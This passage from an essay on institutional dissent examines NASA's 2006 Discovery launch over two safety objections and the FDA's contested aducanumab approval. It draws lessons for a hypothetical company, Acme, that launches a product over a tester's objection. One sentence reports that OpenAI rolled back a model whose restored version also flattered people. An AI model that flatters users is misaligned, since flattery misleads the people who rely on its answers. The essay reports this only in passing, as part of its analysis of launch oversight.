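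NASA tries to prevent overuse by limiting which objections qualify as formal dissents. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides, excludes complaints such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." The handbook also requires a clear and sound rationale. These rules are reasonable for engineers arguing about a fuel tank, but Acme's tester might not qualify because she can't find a prompt that reliably shows the fault. A company that copied NASA's procedure would still need something like the one-week hold to give her time to build a case.

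### Discovery's launch over two objections

In June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery. Foam from small ramps on the fuel tank could break off and fatally damage the shuttle. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that engineers considered such damage "probable" over about 100 flights. If that means a 50% chance, the risk was about 0.7% on each flight, or 11% over the 17 flights NASA still planned.

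Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called it unprecedented to launch after those two offices had found the risk unacceptable.

The procedure worked better than it had before Columbia. The objections reached Griffin in writing, and he had to take personal responsibility for the risk. O'Connor had voted no partly to make sure of that. He and Scolese then wrote by hand on the launch certificate that they wouldn't fight the decision, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

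Like a rollback at a software company, that shelter reduced *L*, in this case from the loss of a crew to the loss of a shuttle. But another shuttle would have had to bring the astronauts home, and it would have had the same ramps. O'Connor admitted that NASA would have faced a difficult decision about launching it. OpenAI had a similar problem when it rolled back HH, because the version it restored also flattered people.

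Griffin was also judging with a launch target of his own, because he wanted to finish building the space station before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Since he had attended the review, O'Connor and Scolese had nobody left to appeal to inside NASA.

Discovery flew in July and returned safely. With a risk below 1%, that was the likely outcome whether Griffin's decision was wise or reckless.

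### The FDA's approval of aducanumab

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell, and it often consults outside experts whose advice it can reject. Its 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was much like a product launch where the metric looks good but experts object. The drug removed amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from patients' brains, but it was unclear whether the patients did any better.

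Biogen, the manufacturer of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, had stopped two large trials in 2019 after an independent analysis predicted they would fail. Later analysis suggested that the drug had worked in one of them. In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisers whether that trial could reasonably be treated as the main evidence for the drug. Ten said no and one was uncertain, according to *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). Billy Dunn ran the FDA's neuroscience office and favored approval.

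The FDA's own statisticians also had doubts, but they had little influence. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the staffs of two House committees, reports that after the statisticians raised concerns, their colleagues stopped inviting them to meetings of a joint working group with Biogen. FDA staff and Biogen then wrote a single briefing document for the advisers, and the statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. An internal FDA review later found that the document had leaned toward approval, though the advisers still voted against the drug.

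In April 2021, a council of FDA experts also gave unfavorable feedback. Within three weeks, officials had switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it improves a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial. The measurement in this case was amyloid plaque. The FDA never asked the advisers or the council about this route, and Dunn had told the advisers in November that the agency wasn't using plaque as evidence that the drug worked. The FDA's head of biostatistics dissented at the final briefing. The agency approved the drug on June 7.

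Dunn sent the advisers his written reasons the same day. The reasons are fairly clear, but they changed nothing because the FDA had already decided. Three advisers resigned. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug center, later wrote that "every opinion was heard", according to The Hospitalist. Even if that is true, the advisers who rejected one proposal never got to consider the one that replaced it. A company that requires written reasons should also require a new review whenever the launch team changes its grounds for launching. Otherwise the team can keep changing its grounds until it finds some that nobody has rejected.

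The FDA also chose to release first and test later, and it gave Biogen a generous deadline of August 2029 to finish the confirmatory trial. The label at first covered Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The FDA narrowed it a month later after criticism. In 2022, Medicare, the public insurer that would have paid for most patients, agreed to cover the drug only for people in approved studies. Medicare couldn't veto the approval, but it in effect imposed the limited rollout that the FDA hadn't. Biogen gave up on the drug in January 2024.

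The case for approval was serious. Peter Stein, who directed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, acknowledged that the evidence fell short of the usual standard but wrote that patients were "desperate for treatments", according to BioPharma Dive. *D* is very high for someone with a fatal disease that is destroying her memory, because she can't recover what she loses while the FDA waits. A high *D* justifies releasing a drug on weaker evidence.

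It wasn't absurd to rely on plaque as a measurement, either. AJMC's *Biogen Abandons Aducanumab, Pivots Focus to Lecanemab for Alzheimer Disease* (2024) reported that lecanemab, a similar drug, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July, after a trial confirmed its benefit. This doesn't show that aducanumab worked. Lecanemab's makers had announced the results of their confirmatory trial months before its accelerated approval, so patients and doctors didn't have to wait years for an answer. If Acme launches over a tester's objection and promises to investigate afterward, it should at least have the investigation running by launch day.

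The health department's inspector general later checked whether the FDA regularly did this. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 accelerated approvals and found problems with three, all of which the FDA had granted despite concerns from its reviewers, its advisers or both. Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. The inspector general recommended that the FDA specify when it must consult its accelerated approval council, an internal body that can only give advice. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.
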